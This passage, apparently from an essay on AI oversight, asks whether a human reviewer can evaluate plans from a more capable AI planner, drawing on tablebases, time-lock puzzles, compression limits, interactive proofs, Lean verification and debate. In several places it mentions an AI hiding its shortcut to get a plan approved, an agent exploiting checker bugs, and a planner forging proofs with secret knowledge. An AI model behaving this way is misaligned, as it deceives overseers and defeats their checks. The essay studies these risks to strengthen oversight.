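No player could calculate 549 moves ahead. With the tables, a computer picks a winning move almost instantly.

The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the long wins that the programmer Lewis Stiller had found with an earlier, smaller set of tables. He wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. The pieces seem to wander for a hundred moves or more before reaching a position that people can recognise as winning. A grandmaster can look up whether a particular king move keeps the win, but the only general explanation for choosing it is that, according to the same table, the other moves don't keep the win.

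Having a shortcut therefore doesn't guarantee being able to explain it. Anyone can read the program and download the tables, and a grandmaster who looks up a position can be as certain of the result as the computer's output is. But the grandmaster still has no reason that would let them judge the move without the table. So if the official can query the planner's stored results, both can have the same foresight, though only the planner did the work to get it, and the official has to trust the table for each answer.

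Storage alone can't cover all of chess, though, because the game has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A neural network can cover more positions by storing less exact information. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how well this works in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish assess every legal move in each position, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. The roughly 15 billion assessments would have taken one processor some 24 years.

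They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those assessments. To play, it scores each legal move and chooses the best, without looking at the moves that might follow. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It sometimes made no progress in positions that were completely won, so the team used Stockfish to help it finish the online games. Stockfish was still clearly stronger with a twentieth of a second per move.

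That was in early 2024. Later that year, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched the strength of such networks with about a thirtieth of the computation, largely by giving the network a better way to represent how squares on the board relate to each other.

Unlike a tablebase, a network can handle positions it was never given, though it sometimes makes mistakes. It learned much of what Stockfish's search found during training and can apply it in a single pass. The chess results don't settle whether networks can do the same for physical processes such as weather or protein folding, which may have fewer regularities to learn. But they do show that a planner that hasn't run a simulation isn't necessarily guessing.

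### A secret that makes the process easy

Two people can have the same computer and the same rules, yet one can skip the work because they know one extra fact. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner designed a process with this property in *Time-lock Puzzles and Timed-release Crypto* (1996). They wanted to send a message into the future by locking it so that nobody could open it without computing for a chosen length of time.

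The person setting the puzzle multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, and publishes n. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this a set number of times. The final remainder unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so ten thousand machines are hardly faster than one.

Take the primes 11 and 23, so that n = 253. Ten squarings give

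4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

(The third number is 3 because 16² = 256, which is 253 + 3.) The answer is 71. Someone who knows the primes can get there differently:

1. Squaring 2 ten times is the same as raising it to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
2. By a theorem of Leonhard Euler, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 powers. Only the remainder of 1,024 divided by 220 matters, and that is 144.
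3. So the answer is the remainder of 2¹⁴⁴. Since 144 = 128 + 16, it equals the remainder of 2¹²⁸, which is 36, times the remainder of 2¹⁶, which is 9. That makes 324, and 324 − 253 = 71.

This saves very little for ten squarings, because working out 2¹⁴⁴ takes seven squarings and a multiplication. It saves far more for a million squarings, where the power in the second step comes down to 56 and the answer is 163. Someone who knows the primes needs about thirty multiplications, while someone who doesn't would need all million squarings if the numbers were larger. With n = 253, the sequence is back at 4 after twenty steps, and an alert solver would notice. A real puzzle uses an n hundreds of digits long, so that nobody will ever see the sequence repeat.

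Rivest set a real time-lock puzzle in 1999, with a 2,048-bit n and almost 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take about 35 years. He could compute the answer immediately. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary desktop. He had no shortcut and did every squaring, but his software was much faster than Rivest had allowed for. Rivest had the number of steps exactly right, but his estimate of how long the puzzle would protect the message was wrong by years.

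The puzzle also reveals something about the formal definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition considers every possible machine. For any particular n, one possible machine has the two primes built in, and it is fast. By their definition, then, repeated squaring with a fixed n is reducible for everyone, including the solver who faces 80 trillion steps. The solver's trouble is that they don't have that machine and don't know how to build it. (Nobody has proved that the primes are the only way round the squarings, either.)

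An official couldn't tell from a proof that a process has a shortcut whether they could use it. In practice, how well someone can predict a process depends on how fast their computers are, what they have stored and what they know.

A secret is also the easiest advantage to remove, though, because the planner can tell the reviewer. Saying "11 and 23" takes a second, and anyone can multiply them to check. The medieval owner of an air conditioner would need longer to learn some thermodynamics, but it is simple enough for schoolchildren to learn. The claim that a planner could show its shortcut to the reviewer is correct here, but it matters whether the planner does so, and an AI that wants approval for its plan may have a reason not to.

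### How much of this carries over to real plans

Tablebases show what is possible in a closed game, where the rules never change, no new pieces appear, and a program can list every position in advance. Nobody can make such a list for an electricity market, because firms invent unforeseen strategies, governments change the tax on gas, and power stations break down. Even in chess, a tablebase for seven pieces takes up 18 terabytes, and each further piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred.

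Time-lock puzzles are artificial in a different way, since someone built them around two secret prime numbers, and nobody built the weather that way. A natural process might obey a law that people haven't discovered, as the planets do in Flint's example, but an irreducible process might equally have no such law, and the puzzle gives no reason to expect one. The puzzle is a better guide to systems the planner has helped build. If the AI also writes the software that several power companies use to make their offers, it may know how those companies will respond to the new rules, and the official won't unless someone tells them.

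The examples also do not show that a planner can predict a chaotic system, because the starting position in chess and the starting number in a puzzle are known exactly, whereas the planner has to measure the state of the market.

A trained network is probably the most likely source of a lasting advantage in the real world, because it needs feedback rather than a complete list of positions or a hidden key. Sotala cites a survey by James Shanteau, which found that experience leads to skill among weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges, but not among stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and court judges. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, and these conditions also make a good training set. An AI that forecasts tomorrow's electricity prices gets a correction every day, but one that redesigns the whole market might see only a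 handful of comparable reforms in a generation, each in a different country and with results that take years to arrive.

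## The view that an accurate model must be one humans can understand

A network that can forecast electricity prices must have captured regularities in the market, because a list of past prices alone would not predict new ones. Regularities allow a short description to cover many facts, and people can learn short descriptions. Teenagers now learn the laws of motion at school, though it took Newton to discover them. If this holds in general, the official can learn any regularity the planner uses, and the planner's advantage lasts only until someone explains those regularities.

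The link between prediction and compression is well established. It is much less clear that the compressed description will be short enough for a person to learn, or that someone who has learned it can use it.

### Comprehension as compression

In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2002) defends the thesis that comprehension is compression. He treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates observations. The smaller the program, the better the theory, and a theory as long as the observations it covers explains nothing. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who noticed in 1686 that people can't tell an extremely complex rule from no rule at all.

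A good forecaster can also compress data. Suppose the planner forecasts each day whether the price will rise or fall, with 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time. A code that uses these forecasts needs log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for each day when the forecast is right and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits for each day when it is wrong. That averages 0.47 bits a day, so a year of rises and falls takes 171 bits instead of 365. The model's own length counts too, so it compresses one year of data only if it is shorter than the 194 bits saved. A longer model will still compress the data if it keeps forecasting this well for long enough.

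Chaitin says that laws are of no value to us if they are too complicated for us to understand, but he doesn't conclude that people can understand everything that follows a law. He thinks the universe may well be complicated, and that this seems truer of biology than of physics. He wonders whether the emphasis on simplicity reflects the human mind more than the universe.

Chaitin also deliberately ignores running time. He points out that simple laws need not give quick predictions, and he contrasts the irreducibility of ideas, which interests him, with Wolfram's irreducibility of time. By Chaitin's standard, anyone who has learned the eight bits of Rule 30 comprehends it completely, but a reviewer needs a model that is quick as well as short. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) builds on Chaitin but describes science as running a model to get the answer before the real process finishes.

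### Whether different minds settle on the same concepts

A description could be short and still use concepts that no human has. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects this to be rare. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposes that for most physical systems, only a small summary of what happens inside matters far away from the system. He adds that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that very different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

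His standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, just as each bounce does on Heninger's pinball table. Soon an observer has lost all useful information about the molecules except their total energy, their number and the size of the box. A superintelligence with slightly imperfect measurements ends up with the same few numbers as a student with a thermometer. So chaos can limit both the planner and the reviewer, and what remains predictable may also be simple enough for both to learn.

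Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into a theorem. Take two observable things, such as the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. A latent is a hidden quantity that someone uses to explain them. It is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the latent, one region tells you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent from either region alone.

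Temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two regions, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof uses mediation, which requires Bob's latent to capture everything the two regions have in common. If Alice's latent is natural, she can recover it from either region, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must fix its value. For the converse, Bob could use the full state of the first region as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee must cover this case, so her latent must be recoverable from the first region alone. The same goes for the second.

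The result also holds in approximate form. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

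The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, which a planner and its reviewer don't. The official can't predict the market as well as the AI can, which is why review is difficult. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation it takes to derive one person's latent from the other's. And, as Wentworth and Lorell say, natural latents don't always exist. In the electricity market, the price of gas might be one, because it affects every firm's offers and an analyst could estimate it from any of them. A secret understanding between two firms might show up only when someone compares their offers. It would then fail the redundancy condition, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

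Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers more cases because it deals with many concepts at once. *A summary of condensation* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. Two agents who describe such data as efficiently as possible, by Eisenstat's measure, will have matching concepts for the clusters and the groups. The match is exact only if a single point is enough to determine every concept that applies to it, and it gets looser the further the data are from meeting that condition.

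Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents may show which variables belong in a high-level law but reveal little about the law itself. A commenter on *The Plan* gives an example. Methanol freezes at −98 °C, and a simulation of its molecules gives the right answer. People can read the simulation's code and draw a diagram of it, but nobody can give an intuitive reason why the answer is −98 and not −96. Another commenter thought that cruder rules of thumb might explain why it isn't −108. If an AI's plan depends on the last two degrees, a reviewer who understands the model still has to take the answer from the computer.

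### When many models fit equally well

Even if humans can't understand the planner's own model, there may be one they can understand that predicts just as well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this is normal for a large class of problems.

Her argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that for many data sets, a large number of quite different models fit about equally well. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If this set is large, it probably contains some simple models.

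They calculate how large the smaller class has to be in an artificial case where it is picked at random from 100,000 possible models. If 1% of the 100,000 are good, a class of 526 is enough for a 99% chance that its best member does about as well as the best of them all. If only 0.1% are good, the class needs 5,156.

"Simpler" in this calculation means only that the class has fewer members, so a random selection of 526 enormous networks would count. The result extends to models that people can read only if those models are spread widely enough among the complicated ones for some to fall in the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a class at random, but they think a random choice may resemble the way some simple classes are distributed within complex ones. Their experiments are encouraging, because on all 52 public data sets they tried, allowing deeper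 decision trees or higher-degree polynomials reduced the error at first but made little difference beyond some point.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) wants a model simple enough to fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables going back to the 1880s. No complicated method beat logistic regression, which adds up a weighted list of factors. Because the engineers could read the simple model, they spotted problems in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions.

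Noise explains the result. When much of the outcome is random, the data can't support a complicated model's extra detail, so many models tie for the best accuracy and some of them are simple. Rudin accepts that this needn't hold when there is little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair isn't random, for example, and she says that "unimaginably complex" networks dominate vision and language.

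This weakens the argument where the reviewer most needs it. If the official can find an index-card model that forecasts as well as the planner's, there was never much of a gap between the official and the planner. If the planner's huge network forecasts much better than any index-card model, the ties in accuracy that Rudin's argument relies on don't exist. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and several colleagues, concludes that black-box models have no performance advantage over interpretable ones. That goes too far if read as a claim about all prediction, but the paper's examples are bail, parole, healthcare and loans, where outcomes are noisy and the claim is much more plausible.

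### Building a model for people to audit

Some researchers would rather build a readable model from the start than hope that the planner's own model is readable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a system with three parts. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

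"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5, where the safety specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is only level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a probabilistic causal model, which machine learning may have helped to write. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

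Dalrymple and colleagues find it "dubious" that any model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they suggest giving up some of the accuracy. Instead of predicting what each electricity firm will offer, the model could allow any offer from zero up to a legal cap, and the verifier would check that the power stays on in every case. An official could understand such a model, but a plan would have to work even under behaviour that no real firm would choose, so the verifier may reject plans that would have worked well.

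They also answer the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. First, they include the model's errors in the guarantee. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong on any given day, a plan that the verifier proves safe for a year has at least a 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%, chance of being safe in reality. They add that the AI systems people fear most are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This is a good reply to the claim that accurate models can't exist, but it doesn't show that people could audit them, because the accurate model might be the AI's own unreadable network.

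The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-authors, has a related proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues for building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier version of Bengio's approach, in which a network learns to produce theories according to how probable they are given the data. Its designers could favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss. That would make the theories easier to inspect, but it might exclude the most accurate ones.

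*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a newer paper on the Scientist AI, bases its argument on incentives for accuracy and honesty. One objection it addresses is the difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it has that people can't check. This would hardly be a problem if accurate models were always understandable.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt to put guaranteed safety into practice, under Dalrymple in 2024. In late 2025 it dropped the programme's original machine-learning plans and expanded the work on mathematical tools. ARIA (2025) explained that AI might change society sooner than expected, that feedback comes much faster in information technology, and that AI could make it cheaper to write software with proofs of its security. According to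 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and Dalrymple has since handed over the leadership. This change does not show that auditable models of markets or societies are impossible, but such models are easiest to build for chips and software, because engineers wrote the rules.

A system with an audited world model can still fail in other ways. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that accurate prediction alone doesn't make such a system safe, because errors in its observations, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

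### How far compression can go

The limit to compressing a string of bits x is its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. The choice of programming language matters little, since a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. K(x) is never much more than the length of x, because a program can simply quote x. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) compares the shortest program to the smallest possible zip file.

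Most strings have no such savings in them, and proving this takes only counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than k bits, you need a program of at most n − k − 1 bits, and there are only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1

of those. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than k bits. With n = 10 and k = 3, for example, there are 1,024 strings and only 127 short enough programs. Fewer than one string in a million can lose more than 20 bits, however long the strings are.

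The market's history isn't a random string, and a network that forecasts it well has found some of its order, so the counting argument doesn't refute the link between prediction and compression. But it does mean that we can't assume any particular degree of compression. A model a thousand times shorter than its data compresses the data very well, but if the data fill a million books, the model still fills a thousand.

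Even a better mind cannot always shorten a theory further. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no shorter one gives the same output, and he shows that an elegant program is itself almost incompressible. If a much shorter program could print it, that program plus a brief instruction to run the result would be a shorter way to get the original output. Any summary much shorter than the perfect theory of a subject therefore leaves something out. That theory is a few equations for the motion of the planets, but for an electricity market with hundreds of firms it might be just as short or long enough to fill a library.

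### A lifetime of reading

Suppose a reviewer reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. That is 30 million words a year, or 1.2 billion over a 40-year career. At roughly 10 bits per word, the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ bits.

Two experiments estimated how much a network can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented facts and found that they could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after rounding each parameter to 8 bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At these rates, a trillion-parameter network can hold 2 to 3.6 trillion bits, or about 170 to 300 careers' worth of reading. A network needs only 3 to 6 billion parameters to hold one career's worth.

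These figures are rough. The largest model in the study by Morris and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their rate to a trillion is a big extrapolation. The estimate also depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter when networks memorised random labels, which would lower the total to between 65 and 70 careers. All three figures also measure how much a network can memorise, and a network that forecasts prices may need far less than its full capacity.

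Dividing the work among many people helps less than it seems. To finish in one year, the official would need 6,700 to 12,000 readers, and each would see only a tiny part of the model.

A better reply is that no single plan uses the whole model. A network that knows about electricity may also know about opera and organic chemistry, and the official can skip those. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that a world model needs only as much detail as the safety question requires. How much this helps depends on the share that matters:

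| Share of the trillion-parameter model that the plan depends on | Words to read | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 200–360 billion | 170–300 careers |
| One ten-thousandth | 20–36 million | 8–14 months |
| One millionth | 200,000–360,000 | 13–24 hours |

Review looks quite practical in the last row, but somebody has to pick out the right millionth and put it into words. The official can't do this without already knowing what the plan will affect, and if the planner does it, the official has to trust that nothing important is missing. For example, if the new market rules would bankrupt a gas supplier and so close a fertiliser plant, some of that organic chemistry would be relevant to the review.

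### What no proof can show

A theorem of Chaitin's rules out proving that a particular large model has no short description, so we can't use such a proof to decide when to stop looking for a readable summary.

Take any set of mathematical axioms whose consequences are all true, and a program that lists those consequences one by one. Then reason as follows:

1. Write a second program, the searcher, that goes through the list until it finds a theorem of the form "no program shorter than M bits prints x", for some particular string x. It then prints x and stops.
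2. The searcher consists of the listing program, some fixed instructions and the number M. Writing down M takes only about log₂ M bits, so if M is large enough, the whole searcher is shorter than M bits.
3. If the searcher ever found such a theorem, it would print x despite being shorter than M bits. The theorem would then be false, which contradicts the assumption about the axioms.
4. So the axioms prove no such theorem, for any x at all.

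Chaitin's own version, in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, is that proving an N-bit program is elegant requires an N-bit theory.

The limit can be surprisingly low. Chaitin notes that Wolfram fits essentially all the axioms of traditional mathematics on two pages, though a program to list the theorems would be longer. If the searcher is 100,000 bits long, nobody can prove from those axioms that any network, whatever its size, needs a longer description than that. At 10 bits a word, a description of that length is 10,000 words, which takes 40 minutes to read. By the counting argument, almost every string of a trillion bits needs a description of nearly a trillion bits, but nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular string does.

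Allowing approximate summaries doesn't remove the limit, because a proof that nothing close to the model has a short description would also prove that the model itself has none. Stronger axioms raise the limit, but only by about as many bits as they add to the listing program.

This helps the reviewer less than it may seem to, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The 40-minute text might be a program that needs longer than the age of the universe to produce one forecast. If the summary also has to work within a fixed number of steps, the theorem no longer applies, because someone could in principle run every program of up to 100,000 bits for that many steps and check whether any of them reproduces the model. There are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ such programs, which is too many to run in practice.

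Someone who believes that a particular model has a readable summary can prove it by producing one. In practice, doubters can only point to failed searches, which are weak evidence after a week but much stronger after years of work by people with good tools.

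## The view that a reviewer can check predictions without reading the model

A reviewer may not need a readable summary of the planner's model. An official deciding whether to approve new market rules has to know whether particular predictions are right, such as the prediction that the rules will cause no blackouts in their second winter. Checking a prediction can take far less work than making it, even when nobody knows a shortcut for making it. This is well established for computations, and in November 2026 mathematicians accepted a proof of 17 million lines on the basis of computer checks. Predictions about plans are much harder to check, because a plan's success depends on human judgement and on facts about the world.

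### Catching a false sum with random questions

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The proof is designed so that an honest prover succeeds if the statement is true and any prover almost certainly fails if it is false. Here the planner is the prover, and a short program on the official's computer can act as the verifier.

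Many of these proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990. It lets a reviewer check the sum of a formula's values without adding them up. Suppose the planner claims that the values of g(x, y) = x + 2xy add up to 4 when x and y can each be 0 or 1. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 101.

1. The planner adds g(X, 0) = X to g(X, 1) = 3X and sends the result, 4X. The official puts in 0 and 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed.
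2. The official picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 4X is then 20, the planner now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The planner sends g(5, Y), which is 5 + 10Y. The official puts in 0 and 1 again and gets 5 + 15 = 20.
4. The official picks another random number, say 7, for which 5 + 10Y is 75.
5. The official works out g(5, 7) directly. It is 5 + 70 = 75, so the official accepts the claim.

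Suppose the planner claims that the sum is 5. It can't send 4X, because 0 + 4 isn't 5, so it has to send a different line, such as 5X. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so the chance that the official's random number picks that point is at most 1 in 101. Otherwise the planner has to defend another false claim in the next round, with the same odds. The chance that the official accepts the false sum is therefore at most 2 in 101.

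The official's numbers have to be unpredictable. If the planner knew that the first number would be 5, it could send 23 + 60X. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 23 + 83 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101, so the line passes the first test. At X = 5 it gives 323, which leaves a remainder of 20, the true value. The planner could answer everything after that honestly.

The protocol saves no work when there are only four values to add. A formula with 30 such variables has over a billion values, but the official needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. Using a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 101 would cut the chance of a successful lie to less than one in 10¹⁶, as long as the formula contains no squares or higher powers.

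### From sums to long simulations

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum extended this to whole computations in *Delegating Computation* (2008). They arrange a computation in layers, so that each value depends only on values in the layer before. A claim about the output then amounts to a claim about a sum over the previous layer, and sumcheck reduces that to a claim about the layer at one random point. The same step is repeated layer by layer until the claim is about the input, which the official can look up. The official's work grows mainly with the number of layers (the depth) and hardly at all with the number of operations in each layer.

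For example, finding Rule 30's millionth centre cell takes about a trillion cell updates. The cells in a row don't depend on each other, so each row forms a single layer, and there are about a million layers. If the planner supplies a proof with its answer, and checking each layer takes a few hundred operations, the reviewer can check the answer with thousands of times less work than the planner did to find it.

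This helps less with long sequential runs. In the repeated squaring behind time-lock puzzles, the depth is the number of steps, so the check takes about as much computation as the run. A simulation of something irreducible may well be sequential in the same way, at least if it tracks only a few quantities over a very long time.

In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a protocol that avoids this problem. The planner reports the state of the computation at a series of checkpoints, which splits one claim about a long run into many claims about shorter ones. The protocol checks the shorter claims together, which takes much less work than checking them one by one, and it can split them again. The official's work grows with some power of the memory used, but only with a small power of the running time. The protocol therefore suits repeated squaring, which stores a single number,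 much better than Rule 30, whose rows widen in proportion to the length of the run.

Succinct cryptographic arguments avoid both drawbacks. The planner records every step of the run and encodes the record so redundantly that one wrong step would spoil a large part of it. It then sends the official a short fingerprint of the encoded record, which prevents it from changing the record later, and the official asks to see a few randomly chosen places. The official's work grows only with a power of the logarithm of the running time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace these arguments to Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali in the 1990s and note that such protocols are already widely used.

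A planner can fingerprint a neural network in the same way. It could then prove that a forecast came from that network, and the official would not have to look at the parameters.

These arguments are only as secure as their cryptography. A planner that could make two different records with the same fingerprint might be able to prove something false. The protection is therefore weakest against the most capable planners, whereas sumcheck works against a prover with any amount of computing power.

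### Slow to compute and quick to check

*Verifiable Delay Functions* (2018), by Dan Boneh, Joseph Bonneau, Benedikt Bünz and Ben Fisch, describes functions that take a chosen number of steps to compute, even on many processors at once, but whose answers anyone can check quickly. Benjamin Wesolowski soon found a simple way to build one with repeated squaring.

In the small time-lock puzzle with n = 253, ten squarings raised 2 to the power 1,024 and gave 71. Wesolowski's check of that answer works like this:

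1. Once the planner has announced 71, the official picks a random prime, say 7.
2. The planner divides 1,024 by 7, which gives 146 with remainder 2. It sends the value of 2¹⁴⁶, which is 31.
3. The official works out the remainder 2 separately and checks that 31⁷ × 2² comes to 71. It does, because 7 × 146 + 2 = 1,024.

The official can check the result without doing the ten squarings, and checking would take hardly any more work if there were ten trillion. The result of Bernard Fabrot's three and a half years of squaring could have come with a proof that takes several hundred multiplications to check.

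But the check is evidence that the planner did the squarings only if the planner doesn't know that 253 is 11 × 23. Someone who knows the two primes can skip the squarings. They can also find a seventh root of almost any number modulo 253, which lets them make false answers pass. If the planner announces the false answer 72 and then sends 200, the official finds that 200⁷ × 2² does equal 72 modulo 253.

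If repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, a process can be slow for everyone to compute even though everyone can easily check its result. This is the strongest reply to the claim that a reviewer has to share the planner's simulation or its shortcut.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. He released no paper with it, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that someone has checked exhaustively, generally with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

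The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They gave four reasons:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
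4. Several checking programs, including some by outside contributors, had accepted the proof.

People had to read only the theorem's statement, which takes up two lines in Lean. Computers checked the rest. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker accepted the full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. A person reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost twelve years to read the whole proof.

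These checkers save people from reading the proof and don't have to find it, but unlike sumcheck, they go through every step.

A complete explanation for humans did not exist when the communities certified the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a 265-page draft guide that he wrote with three AI systems. It reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this figure was a joke and that the real one was about 60,000. In his announcement, Alpöge said that he had released only the Lean code because it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post something so massive and unreadable. He later wrote that he had aimed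 for length in the written version because he figured "I can't produce anything readable anyway", and he bet that most of the proof would turn out to be unnecessary.

Two days after he wrote that, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein confirmed it with six checkers the following day. So the failure to find a short proof in the first few days was indeed weak evidence that none existed. But people could know the theorem was true without waiting for a shorter proof.

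The human part of the check can go wrong, even though it is small. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but the reverse mistake is more dangerous, because someone can prove a statement that is weaker than it looks. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

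Some statements are also long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom announced it had formally proved, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. A plan's full definition of success could also go unchecked if it ran to thousands of lines.

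The checking program could be wrong too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found several bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI got better at finding them. Some began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he had still written a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche is the checker that took 3 minutes 15 seconds.

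### Plans that depend on human judgement

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but people don't agree on what makes electricity rules good. An official could perhaps formally define a blackout, but would struggle to do the same for a fair price or an acceptable risk to small firms.

Ordinary interactive proofs can't simply treat a person's judgement as one more step in the computation. In the sumcheck example, the official had to evaluate g(5, 7), although x and y were only supposed to be 0 or 1. If g were a person's verdict on a set of rules, where x = 1 means the rules include a price cap and x = 0 means they don't, there would be no verdict for x = 5. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that can consult a black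 box such as human judgement.

Their alternative is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a human judges. Suppose the first AI claims that the new rules will prevent blackouts. The second objects that supply will fall short on very cold evenings. The first replies that reserve plants can start within an hour, and the second answers that the largest of them needs six. The official can settle this by checking that plant's records, without understanding the rest of the forecast.

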